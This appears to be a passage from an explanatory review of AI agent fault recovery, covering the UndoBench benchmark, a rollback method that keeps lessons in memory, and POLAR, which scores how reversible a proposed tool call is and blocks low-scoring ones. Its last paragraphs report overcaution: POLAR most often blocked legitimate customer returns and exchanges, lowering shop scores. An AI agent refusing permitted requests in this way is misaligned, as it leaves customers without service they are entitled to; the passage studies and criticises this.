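Agents often don't recover well from faults by themselves. *UndoBench* (2026) runs each task both normally and with a fault. On its 12 test tasks, agents passed 2,406 of 2,880 normal runs, but they recovered in only 1,124 (47%) of the 2,406 matching runs with a fault. Because the agents could do these tasks when nothing went wrong, the 47% figure measures recovery separately from general ability.

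A simple remedy is to query the service to check whether the change went through before repeating or compensating for it. In a scripted test on two of the *UndoBench* tasks, one such query confirmed the change in all 40 simulated cases, so the software skipped the retry and had nothing to undo. This shows that missing information can be the main obstacle, although a scripted test doesn't show how a model would behave.

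The agent may also need to remember what it learned before the restore. *Rollback the World, Keep the Reflection* (Yu, Yao and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that restores the environment and the conversation together but keeps a separate memory of lessons from the abandoned attempt. That memory can record that a route led nowhere, but it should not record that the agent is holding a key it found there, because the restore has put the key back. The method raised average success by up to 6.57 percentage points on long tasks in environments that the software could restore. A restore does not reverse a real payment, however, so the record of the payment has to survive.

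### Scoring reversibility in advance

If some effects can't be undone, an agent could check for that before acting. POLAR, published in October 2026, gives each proposed change a score from 0 to 1 for how well the system could undo it. A person first describes every tool that changes something and assigns it to one of five levels:

| Level | Score |
|---|---|
| Another tool reverses it exactly | *w* |
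| It can be reversed while a stated condition holds | *w* if the condition holds, otherwise 0 |
| Another tool compensates for it at some loss | *w* × (1 − loss) |
| It permanently uses something up | 0 |
| It has an effect outside the system | 0 |

Here *w* is that person's confidence in the description. If *w* is 0.95 and a cancellation fee counts as a loss of 0.10, the score is 0.855. POLAR then looks for a sequence of steps that would undo the proposed change, and gives the sequence the score of its weakest step:

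φ(π) = min φ(*u*), over all steps *u* in the sequence π

The overall score is the lowest score of any step, so three steps with scores of 1, 0.99 and 0.855 give 0.855, and adding a step that can't be undone gives 0. POLAR blocks the call if it finds no complete sequence or if the score is below 0.80. Taking the minimum prevents reversible steps from offsetting an irreversible one, but it doesn't add up small losses, so ten cancellations with a fee each get the same score as one.

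Kang and colleagues tested POLAR with six models on simulated customer service for an airline, a shop and a telephone company. Average task scores rose in 8 of the 18 combinations of model and business. The clearest gains came from weaker models on the airline tasks, where Qwen3-8B's score, for example, rose from 0.351 to 0.462. On the shop tasks, GPT-OSS-120B's score fell from 0.455 to 0.213.

The gains from Kang and colleagues' system may have little to do with reversibility. In a separate test with Qwen3-8B on the airline tasks, they removed every level except exact reversal. No airline tool qualifies for that level, so this version blocked nearly every change. It raised the score by 0.087, compared with 0.080 for the full system. A weak model makes so many wrong changes that blocking almost all its changes helps, whatever the reason for blocking them. The scores measure completed tasks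 rather than prevented harm, and nobody judged whether the 1,745 blocked decisions would have done damage.

The losses in the shop are easier to explain, because POLAR most often blocked returns and exchanges of delivered goods, which customers can legitimately request. A customer who asks to return a pair of shoes wants the return to happen, whether or not the shop could reverse it later. A low score is a better reason to ask for approval or hold the effect back than to refuse. POLAR has a setting that asks the customer to confirm, but Kang and colleagues found their records of its results inconsistent and withheld them.
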